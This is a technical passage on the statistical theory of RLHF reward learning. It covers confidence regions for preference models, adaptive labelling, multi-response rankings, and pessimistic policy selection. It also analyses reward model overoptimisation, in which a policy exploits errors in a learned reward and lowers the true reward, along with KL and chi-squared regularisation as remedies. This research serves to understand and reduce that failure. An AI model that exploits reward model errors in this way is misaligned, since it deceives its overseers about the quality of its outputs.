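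A bound on the average is not yet a bound with high probability. For that the proof uses a tail inequality that Hsu, Kakade and Zhang published in 2012. Zhu and colleagues leave the constant open, but it is easy to track. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared norm of the gradient is at most $\frac{1}{4n}\big(d + 2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)\big)$, and so

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\|^2_{\Sigma} \;\le\; \frac{d + 2\sqrt{d \log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}.$$

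### An ellipsoid, and an interval for one gap

The radius $\rho$ is the square root of the right-hand side. The confidence region is the set of all allowed $\theta$ with $\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le \rho$. It is an ellipsoid around the estimate, cut off where the length of $\theta$ exceeds $B$. The ellipsoid extends $\rho/\sqrt{\mu + \lambda}$ both ways from the estimate along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, so it is long in directions where the data contain few or small differences.

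Suppose a reward depends on two features. In 90% of pairs, the two responses differ only in the first feature, by 1, and in the other 10% they differ only in the second, also by 1. The eigenvalues are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the ellipsoid is three times as long in the second direction as in the first. If a third feature never differs within a pair, the region extends to the limit $B$ in that direction.

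For a pair with feature difference $D$, whether or not it was in the data, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns the region into an interval:

$$\big|D^{\top}\hat\theta - D^{\top}\theta^{*}\big| \;\le\; \rho\,\sqrt{D^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}D}.$$

All such intervals hold at once whenever $\theta^{*}$ lies in the region, so one can choose the pair after looking at the fitted rewards.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use the same step for whole policies. They replace $D$ by the policy's average feature vector and obtain an interval for its average reward. Their setting has two groups of labellers, and the aim is to maximise reward for one group while guaranteeing a minimum for the other. They fit one reward per group and compute a region for each. Since the interval for the average reward also holds for policies chosen after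 seeing the data, it can certify the very policy that training produced. (Pessimism, the rule of choosing the policy whose lowest plausible value is highest, depends on the same property.)

They also study when the data will cover all directions, assuming that both responses come independently from one policy and that their features have length at most 1. The eigenvalues of the expected design covariance then sum to at most 2, so the smallest, $\mu_{\min}$, is at most $2/d$. Their lemma guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue in the actual data is at least $\mu_{\min}/2$ once $n \ge (32/\mu_{\min})\log(3d/\delta)$. For $d = 768$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this condition means at least 132,000 comparisons, even in the best case, where the features vary equally in all directions. It is sufficient but not necessary, and anyone who has the data can compute the actual $\Sigma$ instead.

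### The guaranteed region against the asymptotic one

Statistical software usually reports a different region, based on the normal approximation. It replaces $\Sigma$ by the information matrix $\hat I$, computed at the estimate, and takes the radius from the chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom:

$$n\,(\hat\theta - \theta)^{\top}\hat I\,(\hat\theta - \theta) \;\le\; \chi^2_{d,\,1-\delta}.$$

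Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe an ellipsoid of this kind for estimated policy values. Its coverage approaches $1-\delta$ as $n$ grows with $d$ fixed, but is not guaranteed for any given $n$. The coverage guarantee for the region in the previous paragraphs holds for every $n$ if its assumptions are met.

The difference in size is large. The running example has 100 comparisons of A against B and 100 of B against C. If we know that no gap exceeds 2, then $\gamma = 0.105$. The rewards sum to zero, which leaves two free dimensions.

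| Region for the gap between A and B, 95% | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Asymptotic, this gap only | 0.44 |
| Asymptotic, all gaps at once | 0.55 |
| Guaranteed ellipsoid | 3.42 |

An interval of ±3.42 is useless here because the gap was already known to lie between −2 and 2. The guaranteed ellipsoid would need about 60 times as many labels, or 12,000, to match the first row. A factor of 3.4 comes from covering all directions at once with a finite sample, and the remaining factor of about 18 comes from the curvature. In the asymptotic variance, the noise cancels one factor of the curvature, which leaves $1/(p(1-p))$, or 5.1 at a gap of 1. The proof divides the largest possible noise by the smallest possible curvature, so nothing cancels and the result is $1/\gamma^2$, or 91.

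So the lemma is useful for showing how the error depends on $d$, $n$ and the choice of pairs, but it is a poor way to compute error bars. Later work removes much of the dependence on $\gamma$.

### Pairs chosen in the light of earlier labels

The proof assumes that the labels are independent given the pairs. This is correct when all the pairs in the dataset come from the reference policy. In online RLHF, as Chen and colleagues describe it, each round draws two answers from the current policy, adds the new label to the data and updates the policy, so the next pair depends on all the labels so far.

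Using earlier labels to decide which pairs to compare next can bias the observed win rates. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and a rule compares them, repeats the comparison once if A loses, and then moves on to other pairs. If the data contain two comparisons of A with B, A must have lost the first, so that label is not a fair coin toss given the list of pairs. A's share of wins is 1 with probability 0.5, one half with probability 0.25, and 0 with probability 0.25, which averages 0.625 instead of 0.5.

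One fact survives. Given everything that happened before a pair was chosen, its label still has mean $p_i$. The sum of the terms $(y_i - p_i)D_i$ is therefore a martingale, a running total whose next step always has expected value zero, and martingales have their own tail bounds. The standard one comes from the 2011 work of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári on linear bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward. Applied to the gradient, with $n\lambda$ set to a constant in advance, it gives

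$$\|\nabla L(\theta^{*})\|^2_{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4n}\left(d\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{4}{\lambda d}\Big) + 2\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The rest of the proof involves no probability and is unchanged. The bound holds for all $n$ simultaneously, so it remains valid even if someone stops collecting labels because the results look good.

This bound is larger than the one for fixed pairs because a logarithm multiplies $d$. With 768 features, 74,000 comparisons, $n\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the squared bound is about 5.3 times as large, and the intervals are about 2.3 times as wide before the regularisation term is added. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee used bounds of this type in 2021 for an agent that learns from comparisons of its own trajectories. Zhu and colleagues note that their result is similar but tighter by logarithmic factors, because their data are fixed.

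The asymptotic region has no such simple fix. Chen and colleagues warn that adaptive data collection often invalidates inference methods built for independent data. They report progress for bandits but list valid inference for online reinforcement learning as an open research direction.

Another route avoids the gradient and works with the likelihood itself. For any fixed $\theta$, consider the likelihood of the labels under $\theta$ divided by their likelihood under $\theta^{*}$. Each new label multiplies this ratio by a factor whose expected value is

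$$\sum_{y} P_{\theta^{*}}(y)\,\frac{P_{\theta}(y)}{P_{\theta^{*}}(y)} = \sum_{y} P_{\theta}(y) = 1,$$

however the pair was chosen. The average of the ratio over all allowed $\theta$ is then also a martingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

To turn this into a region for $\theta^{*}$, shrink the set of allowed parameters towards $\hat\theta$ by a factor $c$. The shrunken copy has a fraction $c^d$ of the original volume. If no allowed gap exceeds $R_{\max}$, no gap in the copy differs from the fitted one by more than $2cR_{\max}$, so the log-likelihood there is at most $2cnR_{\max}$ below its maximum. With $\ell$ for the log-likelihood and $c = d/(2nR_{\max})$, provided this is at most 1, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $n$,

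$$\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta^{*}) \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{\delta} + d\left(1 + \log\frac{2nR_{\max}}{d}\right).$$

The region consists of every $\theta$ whose log-likelihood is within this distance of the maximum. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024) built their likelihood-ratio regions this way for a family of models that includes logistic regression. The threshold contains no $\gamma$ and equals 17.0 in the running example. If A won 73 of its 100 comparisons with B, the region allows gaps from −0.23 up to the limit of 2. This range is still much wider than the asymptotic interval, but unlike the guaranteed ellipsoid, the region excludes some gaps, and it would do so even if earlier labels had determined the schedule.

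### Reward classes without a fixed feature vector

The number $d$ measures how many different reward functions we have to tell apart using the data. For a nonlinear class, we can count the functions instead. Suppose first that the class contains $N$ reward functions, including the true $r^{*}$, and that the pairs are fixed in advance.

For one candidate $r$ and one pair, let $p$ be the true win probability and $q$ the candidate's. The square root of the likelihood ratio has expected value $\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} = 1 - H^2$, where $H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is zero only if $p = q$. Over all $n$ labels the expected value is a product, and it is at most $\exp(-\sum_i H_i^2)$. A candidate that gives wrong win probabilities is therefore exponentially unlikely to fit the labels as well as the truth does. Markov's inequality, applied to all $N$ candidates together, yields for the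 MLE

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

A difference of $x$ between two reward gaps changes the win probability by at least $\gamma x$, and $(p-q)^2 \le 2H^2$, so the average squared error of the gap is at most $2\log(N/\delta)/(\gamma^2 n)$. This is the earlier bound with $\log N$ in place of $d$. The factor $\gamma$ enters only when win probabilities are converted back to rewards.

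For an infinite class, the argument uses a covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every reward in the class agrees with one of them to within $\varepsilon$ on all gaps. With $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the approximation changes the total log-likelihood by at most 1. For linear rewards, the logarithm of the covering number is at most $d\log(1 + 4Bn)$, so the general argument recovers the dependence on dimension, with an extra logarithmic factor. Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND algorithm (2024) builds its confidence set from a closely related count, and Latham and Moharrami credit it with extending the theory to a broader class of reward functions.

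Counting the functions a neural reward model can represent does not give a useful bound. Seven billion 16-bit weights can represent at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ functions, so $\log N$ is about 78 billion, far more than the number of labels in any dataset. A useful bound has to use the fact that training reaches only some of these functions, or that most of them behave alike on real text.

For smooth nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues replace the features with the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters, which makes the reward approximately linear near $\theta^{*}$. This adds a term to the bound that is proportional to the second derivative of the reward and does not shrink as $n$ grows. They leave open whether this term can be removed. The region also cannot be computed exactly from data, because the gradients are taken at the unknown $\theta^{*}$.

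### Rankings of several responses

Labellers for InstructGPT did not choose between two responses. They ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split every ranking into pairs. The usual model for a full ranking is the Plackett-Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x, y_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r(x, y_k)}}.$$

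For $K = 2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, and for larger $K$ the chance that one given response ranks above another still follows Bradley-Terry.

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, but their labels are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Multiplying the pair probabilities treats the labels as independent. For three responses with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, this gives a total probability of 0.13 to the two circular outcomes, in which each response beats exactly one of the others, although no ranking can produce them.

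One estimator for rankings of $K$ responses maximises their Plackett-Luce likelihood, and another minimises the sum of the pairwise logistic losses, as if the pairs were independent. Zhu and colleagues show that both converge to the true parameter $\theta^{*}$. The pairwise estimator converges because each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the expected gradient at $\theta^{*}$ is still zero. Its error bound for $n$ rankings has the same form as the bound for $n$ single comparisons. Their bound for the full-likelihood estimator contains an additional factor of $K^4$, which is 6,561 for nine responses, but they suspect that their analysis is loose.

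The large-sample covariances support that suspicion. For the full likelihood, $\sqrt{n}(\hat\theta - \theta^{*})$ tends to a normal distribution with covariance $I^{-1}$, where

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\mathrm{Cov}_j(\phi)\right]$$

and $\mathrm{Cov}_j(\phi)$ is the covariance of the features when one of the responses still left at step $j$ is drawn with its Plackett-Luce probability. (The published formula lacks a factor of one half that the Hessian in its proof contains.) For the split estimator the covariance is

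$$V = S^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[GG^{\top}]\,S^{-1},$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the summed loss for one ranking and $S$ is its expected second derivative. If the pairs were independent, $\mathbb{E}[GG^{\top}]$ would equal $S$ and $V$ would reduce to $S^{-1}$. In a real ranking the errors of different pairs move together, and $\mathbb{E}[GG^{\top}]$ is larger.

These formulas give the following standard errors for the reward gap between any two of $K$ responses when all $K$ have equal reward, each has its own free score, and the data are 100 independent rankings of the same responses.

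| Responses ranked | Pairs per ranking | Full likelihood | Split into pairs | Reported if pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.185 | 0.189 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.141 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.094 |

Splitting each ranking into pairs loses little precision. At $K = 9$ it needs 14% more rankings than the full likelihood. Using the split pairs in a standard formula is a serious mistake, because at $K = 9$ the formula gives an error of 0.094 when the real one is 0.172. A ranking of nine responses has 36 pairs but gives only about as much information as 11 independent comparisons when split, or 12 with the full likelihood.

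In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, with three random features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine responses than for four. All of these results assume that people rank by the Plackett-Luce rule. If people are careless about the lower places, the full likelihood uses the wrong model for those choices.

### Features that are themselves uncertain

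Some of the work of 2026 asks what happens to the region when the features contain errors. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that sees a user's text and clicks but not the user's goals. It infers a probability distribution over the hidden state, using a model that it has learned from data, and computes the features from that distribution. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the average error of the inferred distributions, the error of the reward parameter is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

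$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma\sqrt{\zeta}} \;+\; \sqrt{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ plays the part of $\lambda$. More comparisons reduce only the first term. The proof needs $\zeta$ to be at least roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, which leaves a floor of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Halving that floor takes a fourfold improvement in the model of the hidden state.

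A similar difficulty arises whenever training a language model changes its features along with the last layer. Latham and Moharrami point out that the bound does not automatically apply to reward models trained this way. They add that fitting a linear layer on frozen features does not show that the true reward is linear in those features, and that the error from wrongly assuming so may not vanish with more labels.

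Their own experiment keeps the features frozen. It uses 768 numbers per response from a sentence encoder and about 74,000 comparisons labelled for safety and helpfulness. The larger of the two fitted parameter vectors has norm 116. A limit $B$ large enough to include this vector makes $\gamma$ about $10^{-101}$, and the guaranteed ellipsoid then contains every parameter the model allows.

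## From an uncertain reward to a worse policy (2022 to 2024)

RLHF picks one reward from the confidence region, usually the MLE, and trains a policy on it as if it were exact. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that as they optimised a policy against a learned reward, the true reward of its responses first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. They call this overoptimisation.

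### The rise and fall of the true reward

Human labellers would have been too expensive for such measurements, so the three OpenAI researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model defined the true or "gold" reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used the remaining 10,000 as a test set. The experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but the design is still instructive because it supplies the true reward of every response.

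The gold labels had no noise, because the response with the higher gold score always won. The errors in the learned rewards therefore came from limited data and limited model size. With human labellers, label noise is a further source of error.

The experiment used two ways of optimising. Best-of-$m$ sampling draws $m$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in most of these runs without a KL penalty. Let $u$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the gold reward of that policy to zero. The gold reward then followed

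$$R_{\text{best-of-}m}(u) = u\,(a - b\,u), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(u) = u\,(a - b\log u),$$

with coefficients $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. The second curve peaks at $u = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $u = e^{a/b}$, so the best policy appears at 37% of the distance at which training has undone all its gains. Gao and his co-authors chose the first formula from data up to $m = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $m = 60{,}000$, a genuine prediction.

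More labels raised the gold reward and reduced its later fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but making four passes over the same labels did not help. The coefficients did not depend on the number of labels in any simple way, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiment yielded no explicit law for that relationship.

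The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. A parabola in $u$ fits about as well, so the fit is only weak evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

### Why maximisation finds the errors

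An error of the same size everywhere would not produce the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise. If the true rewards have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, a response that scores 2 above average has an expected true reward of $2 \times 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6$ above average. This is less than the score, but a higher score still means a higher true reward on average. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed fall that the learned reward must contain some other kind of error.

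Uneven errors in the estimated rewards can lead to a worse policy even when the average error is small. Suppose labellers have compared 99 responses with true reward 0 often enough that each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and a further response has true reward −1 and a standard error of 2. The root-mean-square error over all 100 is only 0.22, and it would be smaller over the labelled pairs, since the last response hardly appears in them. Picking the response with the highest estimate selects the bad one about 27% of the time, compared with 1% for a random draw.

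Maximising the learned reward thus favours responses whose reward the model overestimates, and the largest overestimates occur where there is little data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may extend this rule to lengths outside that data, and the optimiser will produce answers of those lengths. They attribute the fall mainly to this kind of error.

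### Four responses and one unlucky label

Zhu and colleagues used a very small example to prove a theorem about this problem. One prompt has four responses, and the true parameter is $\theta^{*} = (-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$, where the third entry only makes the sum zero. Labellers compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ $n - 1$ times and $y_2$ with $y_3$ once.

| Response | Features | True reward | Reward under the MLE if $y_2$ beats $y_3$, large $n$ |
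|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| $y_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| $y_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $y_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The many comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ determine $\theta_2$. Only the single comparison of $y_2$ with $y_3$ carries information about $\theta_1$, and $y_2$, the worse response, wins it with probability $s(-1) = 0.27$. If $y_2$ wins, the likelihood keeps increasing with $\theta_1$, so the MLE of $\theta_1$ is as high as the limit of 2 on the length of $\theta$ allows. This gives $\theta_1 \approx 1.36$, although the true value is −1.

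A policy that picks the highest estimated reward then picks $y_1$ and loses 1.0 compared with the best response, $y_4$. The upset has the same probability at every $n$, so the expected loss does not shrink as $n$ grows. The theorem's lower bound on this loss is 0.1 for every $n > 1$. The published proof covers only $n > 500$, but the example also works for smaller $n$. The policy picks $y_1$ or $y_2$ whenever the estimate of $\theta_1$ is positive. After an upset, the estimate is positive unless $y_1$ also beat $y_2$ nearly every time, which has a probability of at most 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26.

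If $y_3$ wins, the MLE is wrong in the other direction, with $\theta_1 \approx -1.46$. That error does almost no harm, because it only makes two bad responses look worse.

The example depends on comparing $y_2$ with $y_3$ only once. If even 1% of all comparisons were of this pair, the MLE would eventually get $\theta_1$ right.

### Choosing by the lowest plausible value

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives. For each policy, their algorithm computes the lowest value that the confidence ellipsoid, with radius $\rho$, allows:

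$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta}\ \theta^{\top}(\bar\phi_\pi - v) = \hat\theta^{\top}(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; \rho\,\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

It then returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$. The first term on the right is the estimated reward, and the second is a penalty that grows in directions with few comparisons. The fixed vector $v$ sets a baseline, which for now is $\phi(y_3) = 0$. (The closed form ignores the limit $B$ on the length of $\theta$.)

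In the example, $\Sigma$ has the entry $1/n$ for $\theta_1$ and $(n-1)/n$ for $\theta_2$. The norm for $y_1$ therefore grows like $\sqrt n$, which exactly offsets the shrinking radius. With the explicit constants of the guaranteed ellipsoid at 95% confidence, the penalty on $y_1$ and $y_2$ is about 26 at every $n$, far more than any of the rewards. The penalty on $y_4$ is $26/\sqrt n$, and $y_3$ has no penalty. So the pessimistic policy always chooses $y_3$ or $y_4$ and never loses more than 0.1.

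Finding the best response takes many comparisons, however. The estimate for $y_4$ is about 0.1, so $y_4$ overtakes $y_3$ only when $26/\sqrt n$ falls below 0.1, at around 69,000 comparisons. The asymptotic interval for the same gap would allow the switch at about 1,540.

The general theorem bounds the loss of the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$ for the best policy. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

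$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|\bar\phi_{\pi^{*}} - v\big\|_{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The square root is the radius of the confidence region, with the same dimension, worst-case curvature and regularisation term as before. The last factor measures coverage, or how well the compared pairs determine the value of the best policy relative to the baseline. In the earlier two-feature example, 90% of pairs differ in the first feature and 10% in the second. The factor is 1.05 if the best policy differs from the baseline by 1 in the first feature only, and 3.16 if it differs by 1 in the second only, so the same guarantee takes nine times as many labels in the second case.

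To see where the bound comes from, let $J'(\pi)$ be $J(\pi)$ minus the true reward of the baseline, $\theta^{*\top}v$. The loss splits into three differences:

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J'(\pi^{*}) - \hat J(\pi^{*})\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^{*}) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J'(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the region contains $\theta^{*}$, because $\hat J$ is then a lower bound on the true value. This leaves only the error for $\pi^{*}$, which is at most twice the radius times the coverage factor. If the policy instead maximises the estimated reward, the last bracket can be positive. It is the overestimate for the selected policy, and bounding it requires data that cover every policy the algorithm might select.

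The argument also works with any other policy in place of $\pi^{*}$. If the data cover the best policy poorly but a decent one well, the pessimistic policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the decent one.

### The baseline matters

Zhu and colleagues introduce $v$ because comparisons determine only gaps. In their example, one prompt has two responses with features $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The difference is $(0, 1)$, so the design covariance is

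$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $v = 0$, the squared coverage factor of the first response is $1/\lambda + 1/(1 + \lambda)$, which goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero, even though labellers compared the two responses every time. With $v = (1, 0)$, it is $1/(1 + \lambda)$, which is at most 1.

As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data, and they remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy. This is true of a policy that maximises the estimated reward, but a pessimistic policy can change completely because $v$ also enters the penalty. In the four-response example, the most common response is $y_2$. With $v = \phi(y_2)$, the pessimistic value of $y_2$ is zero, and those of $y_3$ and $y_4$ are negative because a single label cannot rule out that $y_2$ is better than both.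 The algorithm then chooses $y_1$ or $y_2$ at every $n$ and always loses at least 1.0, which is more than the expected loss of the policy that maximises the MLE reward. The theorem still holds, but its coverage factor is about $\sqrt n$, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

If $v$ is the average feature vector of some available policy, that baseline policy has a pessimistic value of exactly zero. The algorithm returns a policy whose pessimistic value is at least zero. If the region contains $\theta^{*}$, the returned policy is therefore no worse than the baseline, but this guarantee is weak when the baseline is bad.

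### What no other method can improve

A lower bound complements the theorem. Consider all problems whose coverage factor is at most $\Lambda$, for some $\Lambda \ge 2$. For $d > 6$ and $n$ above a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, Zhu and colleagues construct features for which every method has a worst-case loss of at least

$$c\,\Lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Their construction has $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. One response has reward zero. A second is slightly better, and nearly all comparisons are between these two. The third is better or worse than the second by a small amount $\Delta$, independently for each prompt, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve it. Each prompt therefore has $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ labels involving the third response, so the standard error of that response's reward is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. If $\Delta$ is of the same order, every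 method will choose the wrong response on a constant fraction of the prompts.

The upper bound for pessimism depends on $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$ in the same way as the lower bound, so pessimism is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst case, up to a constant factor. The constant can be large, as the 69,000 comparisons above illustrate. The lower-bound construction also keeps the length of $\theta$ below 1, so it does not show that the factor $1/\gamma$, which grows quickly with the reward range, is necessary.

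The result also doesn't make pessimism the better choice in every problem. If the true $\theta_1$ in the four-response example is 1 instead of −1, $y_1$ is the best response. For large $n$, the policy based on the MLE then chooses $y_1$ or $y_2$ 73% of the time and loses little when it does. The pessimistic policy with baseline $y_3$ never chooses either.

### General rewards and whole trajectories

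In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that rewards are linear. They also let labellers compare trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as the movements of a robot. The reward can depend on the trajectory as a whole and need not be a sum over its steps.

Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance of the maximum. It then chooses

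$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\,\in\,\text{region}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is a known reference distribution that plays the part of $v$. They recommend one of the two distributions that generated the compared trajectories. The output is then at least as good as the data in this sense, provided the true reward lies in the region.

Coverage needs a definition without features. For a target policy $\pi$, they take the error that a candidate reward makes in the gap between $\pi$ and $\mu$, divide it by the root-mean-square error that the same candidate makes on the labelled pairs, and use the largest such ratio over the reward class. With a class of $N$ functions, the loss relative to the target is then at most of order

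$$\text{coverage}\times\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For linear rewards the ratio is at most the coverage factor of Zhu and colleagues, with the average features of $\mu$ as the baseline.

Trajectories make coverage harder to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning the algorithm observes a reward at each step, and data that cover the individual steps of the target policy can suffice. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that comparisons of whole trajectories need more than this. The minimisation over the region is also hard to compute in general, so they suggest turning the constraint into a penalty term in practice. (Another substitute, for neural reward models, subtracts the disagreement within an ensemble.)

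### Does the KL penalty do the work of pessimism?

RLHF on language models normally uses a KL penalty and no confidence region. Practitioners usually add the penalty to keep the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as a theoretical rationale for the penalty.

Gao and colleagues' experiments give the claim little support. Runs with a stronger KL penalty reached a higher learned reward at the same distance from the initial policy, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They tested this with only one policy size and one reward model size, and warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

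Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of uncertainty. Suppose both responses in every labelled pair come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and let $e(x, y)$ be the error of the learned reward after a suitable choice of offset for each prompt. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

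The labels control the second square root. The coefficient $C^{\pi}$, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, limits how much larger the error can be on the new policy's responses. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same probability ratio, so a few very large ratios barely affect it.

Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 and, if no two responses have the same score, a $C^{\pi}$ of about 500. A second policy could give half its probability to one response that the reference policy produces about twice in a million draws, and otherwise follow the reference policy. Its KL divergence would also be about 5.9, but its $C^{\pi}$ would be about 136,000. The average error can be up to 22 times the reference error for best-of-1,000 sampling and up to 370 times for the second policy.

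Huang and his co-authors therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Under the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can multiply the probability of a response by as much as $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. With the added penalty, the limit is of order $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. For $R_{\max}/\beta = 10$, these two expressions are about 22,000 and 11. Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of direct preference optimization by replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It also clips the resulting reward gaps to a fixed range.

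An example with three responses illustrates the difference. The reference policy gives an average answer (true reward 0) 50% of the time, a good answer (true reward 1) 49.9% of the time, and a bad answer (true reward −1) 0.1% of the time. The learned reward is correct for the average and good answers but is 2 for the bad one.

| Penalty | $\beta$ | Probability of the good answer | Probability of the bad answer | Average true reward |
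|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 0.73 | 0.004 | 0.72 |
| KL | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The second row is the best that any $\beta$ achieves with the KL penalty alone. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy back from the good answer, and a smaller one lets the overrated answer through. (The KL penalty does better when all errors are small compared with $\beta$, since the loss in its own objective is then roughly the variance of the error divided by $2\beta$.)

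For a finite class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the optimum of the new objective, and with a suitable $\beta$, the guarantee relative to any target policy $\pi^{*}$ is

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^{*}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ limits the reward gaps that the policies in $\Pi$ imply. Only the coverage of the target policy appears. Huang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation is partly a fault of the algorithm, because the same labels can support a better policy.

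The suitable $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^{*}}$, which nobody knows in advance. A $\beta$ chosen without knowing it still gives a guarantee, but the bound then contains $C^{\pi^{*}}$ instead of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^{*}}}$. For a target with $C^{\pi^{*}} = 500$, the bound is about 22 times as large.

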